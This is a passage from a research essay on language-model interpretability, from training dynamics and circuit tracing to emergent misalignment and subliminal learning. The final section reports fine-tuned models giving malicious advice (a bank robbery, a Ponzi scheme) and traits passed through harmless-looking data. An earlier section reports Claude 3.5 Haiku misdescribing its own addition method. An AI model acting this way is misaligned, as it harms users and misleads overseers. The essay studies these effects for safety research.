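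Researchers have also begun to explain when induction heads should form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the weights in only 19 independent directions, regardless of the number of weights, and found in experiments that three of these directions account for the formation of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. This formula may not hold for full language models, but it can be tested on them.

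### Making grammar come early or not at all

Watching training shows the order in which things appear, but something that appears first may not cause what follows. Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions, and she helped to carry out one of the clearest examples. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When BERT fills in "builds" in "The bird builds nests", one head may attend mostly to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests".

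The researchers trained BERT with three seeds. They measured how far the attention heads had specialised by using the heads' attention to infer which words were grammatically linked, then comparing those links with a parse of the same text. They measured the model's grammar by checking whether it rated the acceptable sentence in each pair as more probable. They dated each jump to the checkpoint where the curve turned upwards most sharply.

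About 20,000 steps into training, the heads specialised abruptly, and the loss began to drop steeply. The grammar scores jumped shortly afterwards. To test whether the specialised heads caused the improvement, the team trained further models with an extra term in the loss:

loss = loss on hidden words + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ raises the loss when the model attends to grammatically linked words, so the model learns to avoid doing so, while a negative λ lowers the loss for the same attention. In the models rewarded for this attention, the heads specialised and grammar improved sooner. In the penalised models, the heads never specialised and grammar scores stayed poor throughout.

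Penalising this attention may also have stopped the model from getting information it needed, which would harm its grammar whatever role specialised heads normally play. But that can't explain why grammar improved earlier in the rewarded models, so the two experiments together are stronger evidence than either alone.

This evidence changed the picture given by finished models, as Saphra sets out in her account of the work:

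| Kind of evidence | From finished models | From training |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Some heads attend to grammatical partners | Heads specialise, then grammar improves |
| Comparison between models | No clear relation between specialised heads and grammar scores in 25 copies of BERT | Not reported |
| Intervention | Removing the specialised heads does more harm than removing others | Penalising the specialisation prevents the jump in grammar |

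Someone with only the 25 finished copies might have concluded that the specialised heads were unimportant. Saphra suggests that the copies differed too little in this respect for any effect to show.

Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded for grammatical attention ended up with a higher loss than ordinary ones. In models penalised for it, the loss dropped at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, which suggests that they had found another strategy. Models penalised for only the first 3,000 steps were better than ordinary ones after 100,000 steps, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. But keeping the penalty on past the early drop made the model worse and blocked the specialisation for a long time.

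### Phase transitions and the shape of the loss

Some sudden improvements come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 80% to 95%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 11% to 60%. Barez and colleagues think this explains some reported jumps but not all. Chen's team, for example, found its jumps with smooth measures too.

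Outputs can also change suddenly after a long period of gradual change inside the network. Networks that learn modular addition may get every training sum right early on but stay near chance on new sums for a long time before improving rapidly. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such networks and found that the circuit for doing new sums had grown gradually while accuracy on those sums was still poor. Testing each checkpoint on new sums would have given little warning of the improvement. But the team knew what to measure inside the network only because they had already worked out the algorithm in the finished one.

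*Developmental interpretability* is a research programme that aims to explain a trained network through the sudden changes, or phase transitions, it went through during training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying these transitions with *singular learning theory*, a branch of mathematical statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe.

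The theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. Around some low points of the loss there is therefore more room than around others. For a network with a single weight w, compare a loss of w² with a loss of w⁴. Both are lowest when w is zero. To keep the loss below 0.0001, w has to stay within 0.01 of zero in the first case, but only within 0.1 in the second. If the limit on the loss is 10,000 times stricter, the room shrinks by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, describes this rate of shrinking:

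room ∝ (limit on the loss)^λ

The coefficient λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. (It is unrelated to the λ in Chen's experiment.) When λ is low, many changes to the weights make little difference, and the theory treats the solution as simple.

Watanabe showed how an ideal learner, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, would trade simplicity against accuracy. Leaving out smaller terms, after n examples it favours the solution with the lowest value of:

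n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a coefficient 10 higher. The complex solution becomes the better choice once 0.01 × n exceeds 10 × log n, at about 9,100 examples. The switch is sudden even when the data increases steadily, with the odds going from about 19,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution after 8,000 examples to about 2,700 to 1 in favour of the complex one after 10,000.

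Real networks are instead trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one set of weights without comparing all possible settings. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most of the sudden changes seen in training are nevertheless transitions of the kind the theory describes, because both depend on the shape of the loss. In a comment on their article, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy praises the programme but says it lacks both an account of how ideal learning connects to gradient descent and an account of what makes neural networks different from other systems to which the theory applies.

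The coefficient has still been useful as a measuring tool. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and others, who estimated it separately for each attention head in a two-layer transformer at many checkpoints. Heads that did the same job had curves of similar shape, even though the researchers had not specified which jobs to look for. This led them to a previously undocumented circuit that handles common sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent, such as "either ... or". The method requires a lot of computation, and researchers have used this version only on very small models.

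Hoogland and colleagues admit that the programme could fail, for instance if most of the important structures form gradually or if phase transitions are so frequent that nobody can sort them. The finding that induction-like heads can develop gradually makes the first worry more serious, because induction heads were one of the programme's two main examples. No one has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition; researchers have only matched changes in it to known events afterwards.

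### A prediction about memorised text

The developers of Pythia, a set of open models with public training data and many checkpoints, predicted before running any tests that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw later in training. Intuitively, other text has less time to overwrite what a model sees later. The first experiments found no effect of order, but two later studies with refined methods, by Lesci and colleagues in 2024 and Kuditipudi and colleagues in 2026, confirmed the prediction.

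Changing the method after a negative result is risky, because researchers who try enough methods will eventually find one that gives the answer they hoped for. Stating the hypothesis beforehand reduces this risk, since nobody could then present an effect in the opposite direction as a success. Agreement between two later studies also reduces it.

A passage's position in the training data only partly explains whether a model memorises it. Biderman and colleagues report that models memorise text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. Before that point, a model may not have learned enough about language to store a passage word for word. Repetition also matters. Passages that a model appears to have memorised after training on them once are often built from templates or common phrases, which it could reconstruct from similar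 text.

Developers would most like to know which passages a large model will memorise, so that they can remove private information before paying for the full training run. Biderman and others have tried to forecast this from smaller models and from early checkpoints of the large one. They argued that the forecast should above all avoid missing passages, because a missed passage means training an expensive model that leaks it, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. A forecast that identifies 700 of the 1,000 passages a large model memorises has missed 300, however few false alarms it raised. Early checkpoints of the large model gave better forecasts than small, fully trained models, but the team judged its method insufficient, and the problem remains open.

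### Whether training is too complex to explain

Some philosophers of science doubt that such problems will ever be fully solved. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) point out that people may not understand how a network learned even if they have every weight, line of code and training example. They call this *learning opacity* and attribute it to features that training shares with complex natural systems.

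Training involves feedback, because the update to each weight depends on all the other weights and then changes the conditions for their next updates. Training is also sensitive to small differences. A simple formula from population biology, which repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x), shows how large the effect of a small difference can be. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.53, while 0.52 gives 0.996.

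Stein and Raidl argue that training can be similarly sensitive. In experiments published in 2010, changing the range from which a network's initial weights were drawn altered its test error by up to 12%. In another experiment, an imperceptible change to one training image reversed a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Experts often can't foresee such effects without running the training. Because learning depends on this feedback and sensitivity, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be impossible to remove.

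Stein and Raidl make a good case that nobody will predict every weight, but a useful explanation may not need to. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and Biderman and colleagues cite thermodynamics and genetics as sciences that handle random processes well. Language models also have regularities at a larger scale than single weights. They learn single words before pairs, and induction heads form early in models of many sizes. Runs with different seeds usually acquire abilities at similar stages, although some don't. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that finding the right level of detail might be promising. Properties that vary from run to run, such as BERT's handling of swapped subjects and objects, are harder to explain, and a general account of training may give only probabilities for them.

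### Models that are soon replaced

Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, discusses three objections to "LLM-ology", his name for research into how language models work, whether through their behaviour or their internals. The objections are that even a good explanation may be wasted if the model is obsolete within a year, that language models are tools no more worth studying than toaster ovens, and that they are too hard to understand. He replies that nobody knows how the surprising behaviour of language models emerges from their training, whereas somebody does understand toaster ovens. Widely used systems are also worth understanding, and models can help to settle old disputes about how much people could learn from language alone.

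He accepts that all three objections have some force, but doesn't directly answer the one about obsolescence. The history of induction heads gives a partial answer. Researchers first described them in tiny two-layer models, and years later found that newer models with over a billion weights depended on them for some tasks. An account of why a mechanism forms can apply to every model trained under similar conditions, while a description of one neuron in one model may be useless for its successor. Biderman and colleagues note that even when a circuit survives between checkpoints, the neurons in it often change.

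This defence is weaker when training itself changes. Chen's results come from a model that fills in hidden words, and most of the other evidence comes from pre-training or artificial tasks. This evidence may be of little help in explaining how abilities form during reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can rarely check this on the most capable models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals seldom share intermediate checkpoints.

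## Explaining behaviour by the computation inside the model

Researchers who can't get a model's checkpoints can still study how the finished model computes its answers if they have its weights. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding the parts involved and working out what each one does.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) takes its standard for mechanistic explanation from the philosophy of science. A mechanistic explanation names the parts of a system, says what each part does and shows how their organisation produces the behaviour. Anyone can explain a mechanical clock this way by opening its case. A developer could write down every multiplication a language model performs, but the result would be too long to explain why the model gave a particular answer. The statement that a model "just predicts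 the next token" is too general, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers and so can't explain the difference between them.

The explanation also has to be causal. Millière and Buckner use an account of causation in which X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. Suppose a pattern of activations appears whenever the subject of a sentence is plural. They would say that the pattern *represents* a plural subject only if it carries information about the subject, influences what the model does (such as choosing "are"), and can be wrong, as when it appears after a singular subject and the model writes "are" by mistake.

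### Reading information from activations

Probing tests only whether the activations carry the information. To probe for plural subjects, a researcher would:

1. collect sentences and label each subject as singular or plural;
2. run the model on them and save the activations of one layer just before the verb;
3. train a simple classifier to predict the label from the saved activations;
4. test the classifier on new sentences.

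The classifier is often just a weighted sum. If a is the list of activations, training chooses a list of weights w and a constant b to make this probability as accurate as possible:

P(plural) = 1/(1 + e^−(w · a + b))

A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, an observer might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Probes can also learn much of a task by themselves. For example, probes identified the topics of most Wikipedia articles from the activations of an untrained GPT-2.

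A stronger test is to edit the information the probe detects and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in 2021, using sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, such as "The keys that the man lost are on the table". They trained probes to detect whether a word was inside a relative clause. They then altered the activations at the main verb to indicate, falsely, that it was inside the clause, while changing as little else as possible. If BERT uses clause boundaries to find the subject, this edit should cause more agreement errors, and the opposite edit should cause fewer.

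Such an experiment tests a definite claim about what the model does with the information. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may also store the information in a form that the probes can't detect.

### Copying activations from one run to another

*Activation patching*, the method Sandoval used on the 9.11 error, doesn't require a probe. Millière and Buckner explain it with two prompts:

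1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the France run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Berlin" towards "Paris".

A common measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two words, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Paris" is 4 points ahead of "Berlin" in the France run, 4 points behind in the Germany run and 2 points ahead after the patch. The patch has then produced this share of the full effect:

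(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 75%

Repeating this for every component shows where the difference between the prompts matters. The result depends on the choice of prompts. These two differ only in the country, so patching can't locate the parts that detect a question about capitals, because those parts are in the same state in both runs. Finding them would require another comparison, perhaps with "The currency of France is".

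Patching can also miss important components. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, so the output barely changes even though it normally depends on the disabled part. A successful patch often locates a computation only roughly, because one attention head or layer may perform many unrelated functions.

### Splitting activations into features

Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, which limits their use as a smaller unit of analysis. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons.

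For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present with strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5. This interference does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together and the network ignores negative readings. But each neuron responds to more than one concept, so looking at neurons one by one won't reveal what the concepts are.

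A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to recover such directions. It turns the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called *features*, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Its training minimises:

loss = reconstruction error + penalty × total feature activity

The reconstruction error makes the features preserve the information in the activations, while the penalty keeps most features at zero for each token. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas". The label is a guess at what the feature responds to. To test it, they must strengthen or suppress the feature in the original model and observe the effect.

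A *transcoder* is similar, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the activations it receives instead of rebuilding those activations, so it can replace that layer. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic used a version in which each feature can contribute to all later layers. They trained one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. About 235 of those features were active on an average token.

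They use these features to draw an *attribution graph* of how the model arrived at one token of its answer. A line in the graph shows how much one feature adds to another:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

The full graphs are too large to read, so a program removes the less influential features. About a tenth of the features typically remain, and they account for about 80% of what the full graph explained. The researchers then group features with similar labels by hand.

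To make the calculation manageable, Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns from the original model's run on a prompt and add back everything the features failed to reproduce. The substitute network then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They point out that it may still use a different mechanism, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis to test by changing features in the original model.

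### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The addition of two-digit numbers is one of the clearest cases. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes what the model does with "36+59=". Two paths run side by side:

- One path works with rough sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
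- The other works with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model then combines the results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the correct answer. The estimate only needs to be within 5 of the true sum, since otherwise a different number ending in 5 would be closer.

The last-digit path includes a "lookup" feature that responds specifically to a 6 and a 9, much as a person remembers that 6 + 9 = 15. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the network needs this step because a feature can't detect a sum such as 5 directly from the separate numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. If a feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its totals for the two pairs would add up to more than twice the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add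 up to the same amount, so at least one of these pairs would also activate the feature, although neither makes 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same paths as before and no sign of the method the model described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while gradient descent separately produced whatever computation gave good predictions.

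Evidence for the two paths comes from changing the features and running the model again:

| Change | Text | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "ends in 6" | 36+59= | 95 | 98 |
| Suppress "ends in 9" | 36+59= | 95 | 91 |
| Replace the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 | A journal reference | 1995 | 1998 |

Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact, so the answer stayed in the nineties. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. This is good evidence that the paths are largely separate. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The model adding 9 to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when "ends in 9" is suppressed, and the model answered 91.

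The journal reference is more impressive because it doesn't look like a sum. It cites volume 36 of *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active here too, and swapping it changed the last digit as expected. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

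A tester who saw only correct sums and the model's explanation would have had little reason to doubt that the model used the school method. Wrong answers might have helped, because different methods can produce different errors. Forgetting to carry the 1 would give 85 but can't explain an answer of 105, which could come from a rough estimate that was too high. However, a model that rarely makes mistakes on such sums gives a tester few errors to study.

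Other researchers have described addition in language models differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together make the right answer more likely. This fits Anthropic's account well. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a version of the Clock algorithm, with numbers arranged along a spiral. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features are rough and precise versions of that algorithm, but leave open which description is simplest.

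### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples, including the addition case, from these successes, and say that even in these cases they describe only a small part of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the features can replace the original feed-forward layers without corrections. In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The 50% figure therefore does not estimate how much of Claude 3.5 Haiku the graphs explain. For Haiku, they report a 21.7% error in reconstructing the outputs of the feed-forward layers.

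A more serious gap is that the graphs don't show why the model attends to particular words, because the method keeps attention fixed. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not how induction heads directed attention to it. When the model picked 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph also left out the step that identified the right date. Later work on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added attention to the graphs and confirmed some hypotheses that the team couldn't test before, though many questions about attention remain open.

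These gaps make it hard to interpret a failure to find something. In one experiment, the model had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" made it end the line with "habit" instead. This is strong evidence of planning in that poem, but the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

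Tests of the graphs' accuracy gave mixed results. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the effect of removing it fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between features. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute network and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over later layers.

### Settling disputes about competence

Millière and Buckner want such interventions because they doubt that test scores can settle what models can do. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief tasks, like the one about the boy and his chocolate. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the tasks, which still required reasoning about beliefs, and performance dropped sharply. These results could mean that the model can reason about beliefs but was distracted by the new details, or that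 its original successes came from memorised patterns.

According to Millière and Buckner, psychologists can infer a child's abilities from a test score because they already have some idea of how children solve the test. To draw the same inference about a language model, researchers need separate evidence about the process that produced the score. Millière and Buckner apply this to failures as well as successes, citing Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance.

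When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues intervened inside the model, suppressing the features for Texas and activating those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it identifies the state before the capital. The graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both methods.

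This works because the two sides disagree about steps that researchers can observe and change. It helps less when they disagree about what an ability is. Given the same graph, someone who thinks adding means following the school method will say that Claude 3.5 Haiku can't add, while someone who requires only reliable answers will say that it can. Before researchers can settle by experiment whether a model has theory of mind, they need to agree on what kind of process would count.

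### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even where people agree on what to look for, more than one mechanism may fit the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one. The networks learned simple logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways, including these:

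- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers took one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and searched for explanations in two ways. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of what the neurons in each were doing, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

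They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might carry out each step. Neurons matched a step only if changing them affected the output exactly as changing the step would. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

The weakness of the circuit search is that part of a network can compute XOR alone without the whole network necessarily relying on it. The search that started from algorithms is harder to dismiss because it used interventions on the complete network. Several explanations can still pass the same test, so the critics' argument about outputs also applies to internal evidence.

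The problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations found through circuits from 38 to 910,000. Even a search limited to the last few layers of a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which might rule out many interpretations, but they are also vastly larger than these networks.

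Méloux and colleagues consider several ways to choose among competing explanations. One is to prefer the simplest circuit, but simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Another is to set stricter requirements, for instance that an explanation account for every part of the network, including why the parts outside the circuit don't matter. Researchers could also require several independent kinds of evidence to agree.

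A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique to be useful. When critics warned that one popular method's interventions might activate pathways that are normally dormant, its defenders answered that the explanations still allowed people to predict and change the model's behaviour. This answer is reasonable if the purpose is control and the control works on new inputs, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know what the network was doing before anyone intervened.

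Small networks trained on logic may also be a poor guide to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Are the features really in the model?

Thomas Heap and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2025 by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. These models had learned nothing about language, but many of the features the autoencoders found looked meaningful, and automated scores for how easily a feature could be described were similar for trained and untrained networks. The likely reason is that even random weights give different words different activations, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. The same differences in activations let probes find topics in the untrained GPT-2.

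The features an autoencoder finds also depend on random choices made in training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features in a large autoencoder were shared between runs. Anyone who wants a single list of the model's concepts would have to explain why one run's list should count more than another's.

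These two results show that a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature is more than an accident of the method. Researchers also need to compare their features with those from an untrained network, repeat the analysis with new seeds and test the features by intervention. But the results don't show that every feature is an accident. Different autoencoders might divide the same information differently. And an untrained network can't add 36 and 59, so no feature in it could change the answer from 95 to 98 as the "ends in 6" feature did.

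Barez and colleagues conclude that many features found with sparse autoencoders may be illusory or have no causal role. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a model, but they admit that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy. They also doubt that their kind of transcoder is the best long-term way to find features.

### Is this the right level of explanation?

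In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording question whether a trained network's weights can be explained briefly. The program that trains a network to recognise images or play Go can be short, but the weights it produces reflect a large amount of data and may be impossible to compress into something a person can understand. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that understanding a network may mainly mean knowing its objective, architecture and learning rule, and that neuroscientists should look for the equivalents in the brain.

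This is the strongest case for putting the study of training above the study of mechanisms. It works well for questions about what a kind of network tends to learn, such as why common ciphers are easier than rare ones. It works less well for a particular network, as the differences between the 100 copies of BERT showed. Nobody would have deduced from next-token prediction that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. That description is short and useful, even though it leaves out most of the weights.

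Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a related objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of work have produced few useful results, and that complex systems can rarely be explained in terms of simple parts. Like Benzon, they think researchers should begin with larger patterns. They favour finding directions in a model's activations that correspond to broad concepts, such as honesty, and using those directions to monitor or change the model's behaviour.

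Their alternative still requires access to the inside of the model, so it doesn't support relying on outputs alone. It is closer to probing combined with intervention than to drawing circuits. Lindsey and colleagues reply that researchers who begin with a concept in mind can find only what they thought to look for. They say their own graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they didn't write down their guesses beforehand, so this is only their impression. Researchers can also combine the two approaches, using graphs to propose a mechanism and simpler methods to test it on many more inputs.

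Practical comparisons have given the critics some support. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders and later that year argued for judging interpretability methods by their performance on practical tasks. The result is evidence only against using sparse autoencoders for detection. An ordinary probe is enough for detecting a property, but it won't explain how the model uses that property.

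According to Barez and colleagues, researchers remain divided between this pragmatic approach and a more ambitious one that aims for a complete causal understanding of a model, even if that takes a lot of resources. Most methods for finding circuits explain one output token at a time, so they can't easily explain behaviour that develops over a long answer. A circuit may be only one of several that contribute to the same behaviour, and a change that works in one model may not work in another. Barez and colleagues consider the lack of good standards for testing explanations one of the field's most urgent problems, because researchers have often accepted explanations that merely seemed plausible. They also say that much of the field assumes, largely without testing, that understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer.

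## Finding and removing the causes of unwanted behaviour

If studying a model's training and internals makes the model safer, such study should help people find or fix faults that output tests miss. Researchers have tested this on models with planted faults and on two side effects of fine-tuning whose causes are hard to see in a model's replies.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code and also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

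According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the answers contained secure code, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. The second control suggests that flawed code alone does not cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it, since a teacher has an innocent reason to show a security flaw.

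In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice also causes it. For eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned models on separate sets of these answers, asked the models 44 other questions, and counted responses that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Only wrong answers produced misalignment, and every set of them did. GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars, for example, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

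The rate of misaligned answers depends on the model, the data and the grader. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the 44 questions had risen most.
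2. They strengthened each feature in the original model to see whether its answers became malicious.
3. They suppressed the most effective features in the misaligned models to see whether the malicious answers stopped.
4. They read the texts that activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens the imitation of villains because it makes such advice more probable. Villains also do more harmful things, so a model that imitates them can misbehave in more serious ways too.

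A reinforcement learning experiment gave further evidence for this account. The team rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information about how a villain behaves than thousands of written answers do, so the model had probably learned the character already. In its chain of thought, it sometimes described itself as playing a "bad boy".

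The toxic persona feature explains only part of the unwanted behaviour. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, which other features could produce.

### A warning before the tests fail

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misaligned replies appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%, so measuring activity inside the model revealed an effect of bad data that the output test had missed.

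Testing with more prompts might also have detected it, since a small test can miss a rare behaviour. The result shows that a developer can use the feature to identify a data set that may cause problems. It does not show that the model trained on 5% bad data would have become dangerous later, because each mixture produced a separate model.

Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already studied badly misaligned models. When they searched using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that had changed most. Someone looking for an unknown fault would have to read through such a list and decide which changes mattered, and the researchers do not know how well that would work.

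### Traits passed on through numbers

A careful reader would at least notice something wrong with insecure code. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from data that looks entirely harmless, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses a version of their experiment:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
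2. Have it answer prompts with sequences of numbers, and discard any answer that refers to cats.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student becomes more likely to answer "cats". Cloud's team did not find this transfer between models that had started from different random weights, so the numbers did not seem to contain information that any model could pick up. In their explanation, the teacher is the original model with a small change. If the student starts from the same weights, training it to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its weights in roughly the direction of that change, which also affects its answers about animals. The same training would move an unrelated model's weights in some other direction.

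A more specific explanation involves *steering vectors*, fixed lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Blank and colleagues found that such a vector closely approximates the effect of the teacher's instruction. The student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million weights and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

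| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The percentages come from runs with many different training settings, so they don't predict how often transfer would occur in ordinary use. But each row contains far more successes than chance would produce. A shared base model therefore makes transfer much stronger, but transfer can occur without one.

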